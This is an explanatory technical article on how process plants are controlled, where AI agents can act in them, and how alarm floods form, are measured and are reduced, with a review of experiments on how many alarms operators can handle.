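# AI Agents in Industrial Process Control and the Alarm Flood Problem

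## How a process plant is controlled, and where an AI agent can act

A process plant, such as a refinery or chemical works, transforms material continuously or in batches. Automatic controllers make most of the moment-to-moment adjustments. A chemical plant may have thousands of measurements and control loops, according to Skogestad's *Plant-Wide Control Approach* (2011). An operator runs part of the plant from a control room, while outside operators work among the equipment. When the controllers cannot correct a disturbance, an alarm sounds and the operator has to act. In a severe disturbance, alarms can come faster than one person can respond, which engineers call an alarm flood. The OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*, which reproduces the vocabulary of the international alarm standard, gives more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as an example.

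Process plants have begun to use AI agents. An AI agent reads plant data, chooses actions and either proposes them or carries them out. It may also send the operator predictions, recommendations and notices of what it has done, in addition to the existing alarms. If an agent both acts on the plant and reports to the operator, how does that affect the operator's job of supervising it?

Where an AI agent can act depends a good deal on how plants work without AI, and a single drum can show most of that. Schaffer's *Vessel Sizing and Level Instrumentation* describes an upright drum 8 feet across and 12 feet tall (about 2.4 by 3.7 metres) with 500 gallons of liquid flowing through it each minute. When half full, it holds about five minutes' worth of flow. Suppose the liquid arrives from a distillation column and leaves through a valve in the outlet pipe. If inflow and outflow differ, the level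 keeps rising or falling until someone or something restores the balance.

### The layers of control

A level sensor and the valve are at the bottom of the control hierarchy. They work in seconds or less, and their operation involves no decision-making. The sensor's reading can be wrong. Many level sensors infer the level from the weight of the liquid, so they read too low if the liquid is lighter than the designers assumed. In Schaffer's example, the liquid becomes 10% lighter, and a completely full drum can read 90%.

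Add a controller and the result is a regulatory loop, a sensor, a controller and a valve or motor that together hold one measurement at a chosen value, the setpoint. Nearly all such controllers use the PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative), which in its textbook form computes the valve signal *u* from the error *e*, the gap between measurement and setpoint:

$$u = K\left(e + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt + T_d\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

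A PID controller's proportional term reacts to the present error, its integral term to the accumulated error, and its derivative term to how fast the error is changing. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, recounts that early plants had one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical. The proportional controllers of the 1920s left a lasting offset that people had to correct by hand until the integral term automated the correction. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), puts the number of PID loops in the world at about 5 billion.

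A regulatory loop acts within seconds, but it uses only one measurement. Once the drum's outlet valve is fully open, the loop cannot increase the outflow. If the level sensor reads low because the liquid has a low density, the controller closes the valve to raise the reading, and the drum fills.

The next layer up is advanced process control, which moves many setpoints together over minutes. Its best-known form is model predictive control (MPC). For the drum and its column, an MPC might adjust the heating, the flow returned to the column and the product flow as a group, because each affects the others. At every step it uses a model of the process to predict the measurements over the next *N* steps, and picks the moves that minimise a cost. Skogestad writes the usual cost as

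$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N} (y_k - y_{s,k})^T Q\,(y_k - y_{s,k}) + \Delta u_k^T R\,\Delta u_k$$

Here *y* stands for the predicted measurements, *y*ₛ for their setpoints and Δ*u* for the size of each move. The engineer uses the weights *Q* and *R* to set how heavily the controller penalizes deviations from the setpoints relative to abrupt moves. The controller applies the first move and then solves the problem again with fresh data.

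The weak point of model predictive control (MPC) is its model, which is typically a linear one that engineers fitted to plant tests, so there is no reason to expect it to predict well after a pump has failed or a pipe has blocked. The model also costs money to build and maintain, which is part of why MPC became common in refining and petrochemicals in the late 1980s but spread much more slowly elsewhere. Some plants have an optimisation layer above MPC that recalculates the most profitable setpoints every few hours, but most do not. Much of the industry is not fully automated, and *Supervisory control*, a set of course slides from Skogestad's university, NTNU, lists manual control as still common.

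The operator works through the distributed control system (DCS), which runs the controllers and displays the alarms. In automatic mode, the controller moves the valve and the operator can change only the setpoint. In manual mode, the operator sets the valve position directly. A third arrangement, cascade, matters for AI because it already lets a machine, rather than the operator, change a controller's setpoint. King's *Practical Process Control Part 7* describes a cascade for a drum, in which the level controller sends a setpoint to a separate flow controller instead of moving the valve itself.

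Operators sometimes switch a control loop to manual because it reacts too slowly to a sudden change. An engineer on Emerson Exchange 365, a control vendor's user forum, described an example from a steam system. The level loop on a water drum worked well in normal running but could not react fast enough when a reactor tripped (shut down automatically to protect itself). Operators learned to override the loop and add water directly, when they had many more important things to do. The engineers then wrote a small piece of logic that detects the trip, puts the loop in manual and opens the valves fully. They could do this because they knew the event and the right response beforehand.

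The safety instrumented system (SIS) backs up the operator with sensors, logic and valves that trip the plant when a measurement reaches a hazard limit. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, says the control system should act first, then alarms, then trips, and then relief valves, which release pressure mechanically. The SIS must not share any sensors, logic or valves with the control system, so that one fault cannot disable both.

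A trip is fast. Gould (PTQ, *Revamps 2025 Issue*) estimates that one high-temperature trip at a UK refinery takes 15 to 60 seconds from sensor to closed valve, mostly because the temperature probe is slow and the valve is large. But the SIS can only bring equipment to a safe state. It cannot find the fault or keep the product flowing, and an unnecessary trip can mean a long and disruptive restart. At the refinery, the designers used simulation to justify a five-minute delay on the lower of two trip settings, to give the control system a chance to recover first.

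### What counts as an alarm, and who has to deal with it

Under ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, an alarm must notify the operator of an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition, and it must require a timely response, as exida's *When is an "alarm" not an alarm* explains. People in a plant often use the word more loosely, for anything that beeps or lights up. A high level in the drum is an alarm under the standards. A message that a batch sequence has finished is instead a notice, and a request to enter a laboratory result is a prompt. An alert concerns something abnormal that needs assessment or action but doesn't meet the criteria for an alarm.

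The safety consultancy exida blames part of the alarm overload on plants that use the alarm list for everything the operator might need to know. ISA, the automation society behind one of the standards, added separate guidance on alerts, prompts and notices only in November 2023, in *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications*. Much of what an AI would send an operator seems to be alerts and prompts. A forecast that the drum will be too full in half an hour probably isn't an alarm under the definition, but it still takes the operator's attention.

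An abnormal situation is a disturbance that the control system cannot cope with, so someone or something else must intervene. Under the older definition from the ASM Consortium, an industry group on abnormal situation management, the situation specifically requires "a human to intervene", according to the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* (JPT). The need for a human is partly a matter of definition, because a disturbance that the automation can handle does not count as abnormal, and the operator deals with the rest.

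A high level in the drum might come from a stuck valve, a stopped pump, a surge from the column or a bad sensor, and each needs a different response. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) write that predefined instructions rarely capture this ambiguity. They add that conventional machine learning is good at detecting anomalies but generally cannot suggest what to do about a new kind of fault.

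According to an AIChE article on operator response, hazard analysts typically assume for planning that an operator acting as a layer of protection will fail in one of ten demands, provided that the action is simple and well documented and the indications are clear. This is not a measured rate. The article also cites a study of 11 vessel overflows, similar to the drum example, that found failures at every step of the response. Most such failures happen because operators don't notice the problem or misread its cause. Much less often, they know what to do but turn the wrong valve.

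### How little time an alarm may leave

Process safety time is the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if no safety function stepped in. It is counted from the failure, not from the alarm, and for the drum most of it passes before the alarm sounds.

Take Schaffer's better-instrumented version, in which the level reading covers the middle 10 feet of the 12-foot wall and the high alarm is at 90%. The level is at 50% when the outlet valve jams shut. Each foot of the drum holds about 376 gallons, so at 500 gallons a minute the level climbs 1.33 feet a minute. It needs 3 minutes to reach the alarm. Two feet of wall remain, and they fill in another minute and a half. The process safety time is therefore about four and a half minutes, two thirds of which have gone before the operator hears anything. (Counting the domed top of the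 drum would add roughly a minute.)

A trip leaves the operator even less time. Schaffer advises placing shutdown points no higher than 90%, with an alarm ahead of them. With the trip at 90% and the alarm at 80%, the operator has 45 seconds to notice the alarm, work out the cause and act before the SIS shuts off the feed.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, cite a recommended minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that counts as a safety layer. The drum would allow 20 minutes after its 90% alarm only if inflow exceeded outflow by less than about 38 gallons a minute, or about 7.5% of the normal flow. Akintoye and Harrow also simulated a compressor overheating, a column over-pressurising and a column sump running empty in a xylene unit. In all three cases the time left was well below the minimum, so operator response could not count as protection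 and automatic trips had to provide it.

Their formula divides the distance from alarm to hazard by the rate of change, so it measures time from the alarm, even though they quote the standard definition of the term, which measures from the failure. For the drum, the formula gives 1.5 minutes and the standard definition gives 4.5. A member of the committee for the safety standard IEC 61511 said on the Kenexis (2025) podcast that people often misuse the term and that the committee had defined a new one, maximum equipment response time, to avoid the confusion.

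Sounding the alarm earlier, at 70%, would give the operator another minute and a half. But the level varies in normal operation, and some drums are designed to allow this. King describes "averaging" control, which lets the level drift as far as the alarm limits to keep the downstream flow smooth. With an earlier alarm, such a drum loses part of that buffer or triggers alarms when nothing is wrong, and a plant that sets alarms earlier on hundreds of vessels will have many more of them.

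### Four places where AI can enter

AI can join this structure at four points, in rising order of how directly it touches the plant:

- It can predict or sort alarms, for instance by warning that the drum will reach 90% in ten minutes, or by grouping the high-level alarm with the pump failure that caused it. The plant itself behaves exactly as before.
- It can advise the operator, say to cut the feed by a tenth. This is advisory mode: a person carries out what the AI recommends.
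- It can change setpoints or equipment states, such as lowering the drum's level setpoint or starting a standby pump. These are supervisory actions, and the regulatory loops go on working underneath.
- It can move valves directly, in place of the level controller.

An AI runs in closed loop when its actions go to the plant without a person in between. This is possible at the third and fourth points, and some plants already use AI this way.

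Two different technologies are called AI in process control. A learned controller is a numerical function, trained on plant or simulator data, that turns measurements into setpoints or valve positions. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes such functions replacing the optimisation layer or the MPC. An agent built on a large language model takes in alarms, procedures and plant descriptions as text and writes a response. It may be able to respond to a fault that nobody listed in advance, but it is slower than a learned controller and can name equipment that does not exist.

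For that reason, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, call language models unsuitable as direct controllers. They use the model only at the third point, and a separate validator accepts or rejects each proposal before it reaches the plant. After a rejection, the model tries again, up to a fixed limit. If it reaches that limit, an engineered safety fallback takes over. In the earlier framework by Gill and colleagues, that fallback can be a shutdown or manual intervention.

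In the drum example above, this sequence could use up most of the available time. Vyas and colleagues consider cloud-hosted models suitable where each decision can take tens of seconds. If the agent started work when the 90% alarm sounded and made three failed attempts of 20 seconds each, an operator who had to step in would have 30 seconds left to find out what was wrong and what the agent had already tried.

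## How an alarm flood forms, how it is counted and what reduces it

In the drum example so far, one valve jammed and one vessel filled. In a real plant, the jammed valve also upsets the equipment on either side of the drum. Neshastegaran, Norouzifar and Izadi (2020) explain in *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* that because the parts of a plant are connected, a single fault often spreads and triggers many alarms.

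### From one fault to a flood

Suppose the drum has a high alarm at 80% and a trip at 90%, and its outlet valve jams shut when it is half full. The downstream equipment loses its feed within seconds, so the operator probably hears a low-flow alarm from that equipment first. The drum's high alarm comes 2 minutes and 15 seconds after the jam, because the level has to rise three feet to reach 80%. An operator who works through the alarms in order therefore starts downstream of the fault. *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods* (Manca and Fay, 2024) makes the general point that alarm limits are partly arbitrary, so the most important alarm may not come first.

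The same event may also push a vessel's level, pressure and flow past their limits, and each has its own alarm. If a disturbance reaches six pieces of equipment and each sets off four different alarms within ten minutes, the operator gets 24 alarms, none of them repeats.

Many alarms repeat. Measurements are noisy, so a level hovering near its limit can cross it over and over, setting off a new alarm each time. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that one alarm sounded 22 times in a minute during the upset before the fatal 2022 fire at BP's Toledo refinery.

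A trip then adds more alarms. When the drum reaches 90%, the SIS shuts off the drum's feed, and the column that supplied it has nowhere to send its liquid. If the column also trips, its temperatures and flows fall below the low alarm limits, which engineers set for a running column. These alarms are accurate, but low readings are expected in a column that has shut down, so the operator has nothing to do about them.

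Expected alarms can still do harm. In *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, a study of alarm systems on ships, Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025) note that when protective systems work correctly and cause a flood, the crew can hardly see what failed to trip. A feed valve that did not close would appear as one line among dozens of expected alarms.

According to Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm*, several hundred alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset are quite common, with peaks of about one a second.

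Part of the reason is that alarms became easier to add. In older control rooms, each alarm typically needed its own lamp and wiring, so adding one took some effort. In a DCS, an engineer can add an alarm to an existing measurement by filling in a setting. *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood*, an AIChE conference paper, observes that configuring an alarm takes much less effort than deciding whether anyone needs it, so plants end up with many unnecessary ones. Accidents also increase the number of alarms. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues write that the shipping industry has sometimes responded to accidents by adding alarms, which may make sense in each case but ignores the total.

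### Counting the alarms

The usual threshold for an alarm flood is more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. It approximates how many alarms one operator can handle, which varies with the plant and the person. The ASM Consortium's guidelines, which the CSB quotes, put the most that people can analyse and react to at about 10 alarms in any 10 minutes.

The count depends somewhat on how an analyst divides the time. Many analyses use fixed ten-minute blocks. If nine alarms arrive in the last two minutes of one block and nine more in the first two minutes of the next, the operator has had 18 alarms in four minutes, yet neither block counts as a flood. A sliding ten-minute window would count those 18 alarms together and register a flood.

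ISA published the main American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and updated it in 2016, and it became the basis for an international standard, IEC 62682. ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, based on at least 30 days of data. One percent of a month is about 7.2 hours, so, as the CSB points out, a plant could have a single seven-hour flood, all on one operator's shift, and still meet the target. The standard also calls for plants to analyse the number, length, size and peak rate of their floods, but it sets no targets for those, and the CSB has asked ISA to add some.

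An average alarm rate can hide even more. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) summarises the benchmarks in EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from an association of industrial equipment users. Under that guide, an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady running is very likely to be acceptable. A plant that was silent for 30 days except for 43 ten-minute bursts of 100 alarms each would meet both targets, because it would average just under one alarm per ten minutes and spend just under 1% of its time in flood.

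EEMUA 191 has separate bands for the period after an upset:

| Alarms in 10 minutes | EEMUA 191 description |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | Should be manageable |
| 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Definitely excessive, and very likely to make the operator abandon the alarm system |

The Energy Institute's summary does not label the range from 10 to 20 alarms. The bands are more useful than a monthly average for judging a single bad afternoon because they distinguish 15 alarms from 300.

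Other benchmarks help identify the causes of overload. EEMUA 191 suggests that about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, and that on average fewer than 10 alarms should be standing (active for a long time). IEC 62682 recommends that the ten most frequent alarms make up no more than 5% of the total. According to Schliemann-Haug and colleagues, it also recommends a peak of no more than 10 alarms in any ten minutes. Read strictly, that limit would leave no room for the 1% allowance.

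The researchers analysed more than 40 million logged events from the engine rooms of 11 ships, covering about 2,000 days according to Lloyd's Register. No ship met the peak recommendation. The busiest ten minutes brought 21 alarms on the best ship and 4,691 on the worst. The ten most frequent alarms made up between 12% and 90% of the load, depending on the ship. Ships differ from process plants, and some of these engine rooms run unattended for part of the day. But the researchers chose ships for their good safety performance, so the sample probably doesn't exaggerate the problem at sea.

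### Where the benchmarks came from

Much of EEMUA 191 draws on a survey that Matthew Bransby and James Jenkinson carried out for the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (1997) described the survey while it was under way, and *Alarming performance* (1998) presented the results. The survey used site visits and questionnaires and included 96 control room operators at 15 sites. The operators reported that only 26% of their typical alarms required them to act. Almost three decades later, Schliemann-Haug and colleagues gave an adapted version of the questionnaire to 65 ship's officers, who put the figure at 29%.

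The HSE published the full report in 1998, and the first edition of EEMUA 191 followed in 1999. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) traces how a score in the HSE report became a target in EEMUA 191. The HSE report included a questionnaire on how useful operators found each alarm, and described the scoring weights as "fairly arbitrary". EEMUA 191 suggested a target score of less than 2.0 and dropped that caveat, though it warned that the target was an empirical value. The 2013 edition kept the target and dropped the warning.

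Atkinson then tested the questionnaire on qualified operators from a UK plant, who faced the same alarms in a realistic simulator. Thirteen operators rated 28 alarms in one scenario, and six rated 23 in another. Their agreement was 0.175 in the first scenario and 0.196 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Researchers commonly want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions.

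This result concerns only the usefulness score and does not show that the flood bands are wrong. However, the bands come from the same guide and have the same basis in a survey and industrial experience. It seems safest to read "20 to 100" as an informed rule of thumb, as nothing in this history suggests that operators' ability to cope drops sharply at 20 alarms.

### Removing the repeats

The simplest remedies act on one alarm at a time. A deadband keeps an alarm active until the measurement has moved clearly back to normal. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a framework for running chemical processes with AI agents, gives the rule for a high alarm with limit *L*, deadband *h* and process value *PV* as

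$$\text{on when } PV \geq L, \qquad \text{off when } PV < L - h$$

An on-delay makes the alarm wait until the measurement has stayed past the limit for a set time. An off-delay makes it wait before clearing.

Suppose the drum's level hovers around its 80% alarm limit, and the sensor gives these twelve readings, five seconds apart: 79.6, 80.2, 79.7, 80.4, 79.8, 80.1, 79.5, 80.3, 79.9, 80.5, 79.6, 80.2. The table shows how many alarms the operator gets in that minute, and in ten minutes if the pattern repeats. The last column covers a real fault, in which the outlet jams shut and the level climbs from 80% to the 90% trip in 45 seconds.

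| Setting | Alarms in 1 minute | Alarms in 10 minutes | Time from alarm to trip in a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 60 | 45 s |
| Deadband of 0.4% | 2 | 11 | 45 s |
| Deadband of 1% | 1 | 1 | 45 s |
| Off-delay of 15 s | 1 | 1 | 45 s |
| On-delay of 15 s | 0 | 0 | 30 s |
| On-delay of 30 s | 0 | 0 | 15 s |

With no deadband or delay, a single working sensor produces a flood. A deadband of 0.4% is too narrow for this noise because the seventh reading falls below 79.6%, so the alarm clears and sounds again five seconds later. Even with this deadband, the sensor produces 11 alarms in ten minutes.

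The on-delay produces the fewest alarms, but it shortens the operator's response time in a real fault. With a 30-second delay, the alarm doesn't sound until the level reaches 86.7%, which leaves the operator a third of the original time. If the drum filled at only 1% a minute, the operator would have ten minutes between alarm and trip, and a 30-second delay would hardly matter. An on-delay therefore has to suit the fastest credible fault in each vessel, and a single default for the whole plant could be dangerous.

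A deadband or off-delay doesn't delay the first alarm, but it can mask a second event. Suppose the level in a drum dips to 79.5% and then rises because the valve has jammed. With a 1% deadband, the alarm doesn't sound again because it is still on, and the operator may have already dismissed it as noise.

Shelving lets an operator hide a known alarm for a limited time, after which the system restores it. This makes sense for a broken sensor awaiting repair. During an upset, shelving relies on the operator having understood the situation. At Toledo, an operator shelved two high-level alarms on a tower while it was overfilling.

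It's often better to fix the cause of repeated alarms. On one cruise ship, a researcher spent seven days with the crew working through the ten most frequent alarms. They dealt with six, which had produced about 21% of all alarms over the previous six months. The shipowner later dealt with the other four, which had produced about another 27%. One fix was to top up a tank. Two other alarms came from incorrectly mounted valves, which made their controllers work backwards. A wider deadband might have quietened those alarms but left the valves incorrectly mounted. Both percentages are shares of all past alarms, not of those in the worst ten minutes.

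Toledo gives a rough idea of how far removing repeats can reduce a flood. In the 75 minutes before the fire, 203 different alarm tags (identifiers in the control system) produced 765 alarms, and the six most frequent tags accounted for 47% of them. Without those six, the operators would still have received about 54 alarms every ten minutes. If each of the 203 tags had sounded only once, the average would have been 27. The CSB concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable, which seems right, but they would not have prevented it.

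### Thinning out a real cascade

To reduce the flood further, a plant has to stop showing some alarms that are new and true. In rationalization, a team does this before any upset by having to justify every alarm. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, each alarm needs a defined response, and the operator needs enough time to carry it out. Normal events such as "pump stopped" don't meet this standard, and IChemE (2021), the chemical engineers' professional body, advises against making them alarms. If two alarms call for the same action, the team can usually remove one. In the example with six pieces of equipment and four alarms each, removing half would cut the cascade from 24 alarms to 12.

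The Energy Institute cautions that experienced operators sometimes use an apparently redundant alarm as an early sign of a particular problem. Removing it can therefore weaken their situation awareness, which is their understanding of what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Sources disagree about how much rationalization reduces floods. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues recount an ASM Consortium comparison of two pairs of similar units at one site over three months. The newer units had about 40% more tags but were fully rationalized. The older units had two to three times as many bursts of more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, even though only the newer ones had a trip. *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood*, by contrast, reports that rationalization with fixed settings typically improves average alarm rates, but that a large majority of plants get no real improvement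 in floods. Such rationalization can even make floods worse, because the settings suit a plant in full production, and more alarms sound when the plant leaves that state.

Both accounts could be true. The ASM comparison is based on plant measurements, but the units differed in age as well as in their alarms, and counting bursts does not show how large they were. Rationalization may well remove many small bursts during normal operation but do little to reduce the hundreds of alarms that follow a trip.

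State-based alarming targets those directly by changing an alarm's limit, priority or visibility according to what the equipment is doing. Once the column has shut down, for example, its low-temperature alarms switch off. Logical suppression uses one alarm to control others. If a pump trips, the system can hide the low-flow and low-pressure alarms that would follow. A related technique replaces a group of alarms with one common alarm. With one common alarm per piece of equipment, the 24 alarms in the example would become six, too few to count as a flood.

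These methods can reduce a real cascade, but they can also hide alarms that the operator needs. State-based logic does this if a faulty signal shows a running column as shut down. After the fire, Toledo's new owner wrote a policy that permits suppression after a trip only for alarms that are no longer relevant, and only where hiding them cannot create a hazard. Under such a policy, the alarm for a feed valve that failed to close should stay visible. Engineers also have to define the triggering event and the group of alarms to suppress beforehand, so an unforeseen upset may get no suppression, or the wrong kind.

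Priorities, by contrast, help the operator choose among alarms without removing any. If a flood of 100 alarms followed the 80/15/5 split, five would be high priority, and an operator could conceivably handle those first. But the split describes all the alarms configured in the system, and the high-priority share during a particular upset may be much larger. The CSB also warns that priorities can stop working when the operator is overwhelmed.

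EEMUA 191, as the Energy Institute summarises it, recommends suppressing alerts in abnormal situations. A plant that followed the guide would hide an AI's alerts, including its diagnosis, when the operator might most want them.

### Grouping alarms and finding the first cause

Because hand-written rules cover only foreseen upsets, researchers have tried to learn the patterns from alarm records. One approach compares a new flood with past ones. If there is a match, the system can show the operator what caused the earlier flood and what action to take.

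Manca and Fay describe three usual stages in classifying an alarm flood. Software first extracts features from the new flood, then picks the most similar known class, and finally checks whether the match is close enough or the flood is of a new kind. Methods differ in what they compare. Suppose a low-flow alarm sounds, then a high-level alarm, then the low-flow alarm again. An alarm set records only that both alarms occurred. An alarm sequence also records their order, and an alarm series adds how long each alarm stayed on.

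Each way of matching a new flood to past ones has drawbacks. One set-based method builds a template for every known fault from the alarms that appear in at least half of its past floods. This makes it tolerant of stray alarms and changes in order, but it can confuse two faults that share alarms and develop differently. Methods that align sequences can allow nearby alarms to swap places, but extra alarms may spoil the match. Several methods also copy the label of the closest past flood, so they give the wrong answer if an engineer mislabelled that flood.

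Manca and Fay's own method uses alarm series, the on-off record of each alarm. It slides many short numerical patterns along each record, uses the results to classify the flood, and estimates how likely the flood is to belong to no known class. It updates its answer as the flood unfolds. In tests on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark that simulates a chemical plant, it performed better overall than four published methods and two simple baselines.

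Others have also tried to classify a flood while it is still going on. Tamascelli adapted a language-processing technique that learns which words tend to appear together and applied it to alarms, with encouraging results on the same simulated plant. *Addressing Uncertainty in Online Alarm Flood Classification Using Conformal Prediction* (Manca, Kunze and Fay, 2024) deals with doubtful matches by giving a set of possible classes instead of one, and making the set large enough to keep errors below a chosen rate. This could show an operator more clearly how uncertain a match is, but the guarantee on errors holds only if new floods resemble the ones used for calibration.

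A different approach is to work out which alarm caused which. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), a survey, lists Granger causality and transfer entropy among the methods that engineers use to trace disturbances through a plant. Both ask whether the past of one signal, *X*, helps to predict another, *Y*, better than *Y*'s own past does. In its simplest form, transfer entropy is

$$T_{X\to Y} = \sum p(y_{t+1}, y_t, x_t)\,\log\frac{p(y_{t+1}\mid y_t, x_t)}{p(y_{t+1}\mid y_t)}$$

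If *X* adds nothing to the prediction, the two probabilities in the fraction are equal and the result is zero. A positive value does not prove causation. If power failures stop both a pump and a compressor, and the pump's alarm always comes first, the pump may look like the cause of the compressor's alarm. According to the survey, engineers can remove some false links using their knowledge of how information and energy flow through the plant.

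Neshastegaran and colleagues instead infer the plant's connections from the order of its alarms and draw a diagram that engineers can use to trace how a fault spread. They too demonstrated their method on Tennessee Eastman.

Language models can also provide hints about which alarms cause others. *LMT* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read each alarm's text, without its time, and score how much the wording sounds like a cause and how much like an effect. "Pump tripped" would presumably score high as a cause and "low discharge flow" as an effect. The scores give a first guess about the causal links, which a statistical model then revises using the times of the alarms. *LMT* does not rely on the text alone, because a language model can mistake events that people often describe together for cause and effect. In simulations, the method's advantage was largest when there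 were few alarm records.

However, LMT requires a causal graph without loops, so if one kind of alarm leads to another, the second cannot also lead to the first. Process plants do not match this assumption, because their many feedback controllers and recycle streams can carry a disturbance back to where it started.

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from simulation, partly because public alarm data are scarce. Manca released a new dataset in 2024 (*Nuclear Power Plant Alarm Dataset*) to help fill the gap. Good results on Tennessee Eastman show that a method can distinguish between a fixed list of simulated faults. They are much weaker evidence that it would work in a refinery, where two faults may overlap and operators change valves and setpoints during the flood.

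The most obvious difficulty is new faults. A classifier can at best recognise that a fault is new, which is useful but leaves the diagnosis to the operator. Changes to the plant may be harder to detect. If engineers open a bypass, replace a pump or move an alarm limit, a fault can produce an unfamiliar alarm sequence or one that the classifier learned from a different fault. Even a successful rationalization or a wider deadband would change the alarms that the classifier learned from, so the plant would probably have to retrain and retest it afterwards.

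## How many alarms an operator can handle

Even after a good rationalization, a trip can set off more alarms than the operator has time for. The number an operator can handle depends on how much work each alarm requires, which varies a lot. If a pump stops, the operator may only have to restart it, whereas a high level in a drum has to be diagnosed first.

### The steps in one response

Responding to the drum's high alarm takes six steps. The operator notices the alarm, identifies the vessel and measurement, diagnoses why the level is rising, chooses a response, carries it out and checks that the level comes back down. *Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) divides the work slightly differently, based on what control room engineers reported doing. The engineers often put off the diagnosis. After a quick look they may ignore the alarm, keep an eye on it or try an easy correction "just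 to see what happens", and they investigate if the alarm won't clear.

An alarm flood first makes it harder for operators to notice and identify alarms. Most DCS displays list alarms in chronological order. During a flood, alarms scroll off the page faster than an operator can read them, as Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes, and high-priority alarms scroll off with the rest. Checking whether an alarm has cleared also becomes harder, because the alarm may be several pages down by the time the operator has dealt with it.

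Operators also have to accept each alarm, usually by pressing a key that silences it. In busy periods they may press the key repeatedly without reading the messages, sometimes just to stop the noise. Stanton discusses one system that made operators accept alarms one at a time, in situations that could produce up to 200. Accepting 200 alarms at three seconds each would take ten minutes, before any diagnosis.

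Diagnosis suffers because people tend to deal with one fault at a time. Moray and Rotenberg, whose 1989 experiments Stanton summarises, tracked the eye movements of people managing faults in a process. While dealing with one fault, they would not act on another, even if they had looked at it. Psychologists call this cognitive lockup. Staying with one fault has an advantage, since people who switch may forget where they were, but a later fault has to wait even if it is more serious. An operator investigating the low flow downstream of the drum could see the drum's alarm and still not act on it.

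Choosing a response and carrying it out seem to suffer mostly because of earlier mistakes. An operator who has misread the alarm or its cause may correctly carry out the wrong action.

### Experiments on alarm rates

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and control system vendors, commissioned Louisiana State University to measure how alarm rates affect people. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers each ran ten scenarios on a pipeline simulator. They faced 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes, with each rate run once with the alarms listed by time and once with them grouped by priority.

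The volunteers were students. They responded to alarms about as quickly when ten arrived in ten minutes as when one did, but significantly more slowly when 20 did. David Strobhar, a human factors engineer who works with the COP, told Control Design, an automation magazine, that alarms started to queue at that rate. At 20 alarms, students whose display grouped alarms by priority performed about 40% better than those with the time-ordered list, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010).

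The first experiment used students rather than operators, its runs lasted only ten minutes, and a third of its alarms were high priority, far more than the benchmarks recommend. A second experiment tried to fix all three problems. Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs, with alarm priorities in the recommended 80/15/5 split. The conference version of the same title (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011) reports that there were six runs.

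| Alarms in 10 minutes | Displays tested |
|---|---|
| 15 | By time only |
| 20 | By time and by priority |
| 25 | By time and by priority |
| 30 | By priority only |

Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, which Strobhar wrote with Craig Harvey of the university, reports that the operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. A queue developed at 30 alarms in ten minutes. Buddaraju found that response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms in ten minutes.

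The type of display mattered less for the operators than it had for the students. Average times were better with the alarms grouped by priority, the display 80% of the operators preferred, but the difference was not statistically significant. The display may have mattered less because the operators had few urgent alarms to pick out. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, with 5% of them high-priority, they had one or two, while the students had three or more at only ten alarms. *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response* (Datta, 2014), which reports a later test with 31 participants, found that a revised priority display gave the shortest average times.

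There is some doubt about the 19 and 26 seconds because the operators used different displays at the lowest and highest alarm rates. If grouping helps even a little, the alarm rate alone slowed operators more than these figures suggest. The Chemical Processing article also gives no count of missed alarms, and an average response time can be misleadingly low if it leaves out unanswered alarms.

The operators also took two of the students' ten-minute tests. With ten alarms, the two groups performed about the same, but with 20, the operators were about twice as fast. Comparing a plant's staff on a quiet day might therefore show no difference between a veteran and a novice.

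### Is ten in ten minutes a human limit?

Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the industry benchmarks are conservative and that experienced operators could probably handle more alarms. Strobhar told Automation World that the students' steady performance up to ten alarms seemed to contradict EEMUA 191, which rates ten in ten minutes as "very likely to be unacceptable".

However, that label belongs to the guide's scale for average alarm rates. The students slowed down between 10 and 20 alarms, which fits fairly well with the guide's separate bands for the period after an upset.

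The student data do not locate the limit precisely, because nobody tested a rate between 10 and 20. Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015) drew a more cautious lesson from the data in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, recommending no more than one alarm per minute, which is the familiar ten in ten minutes.

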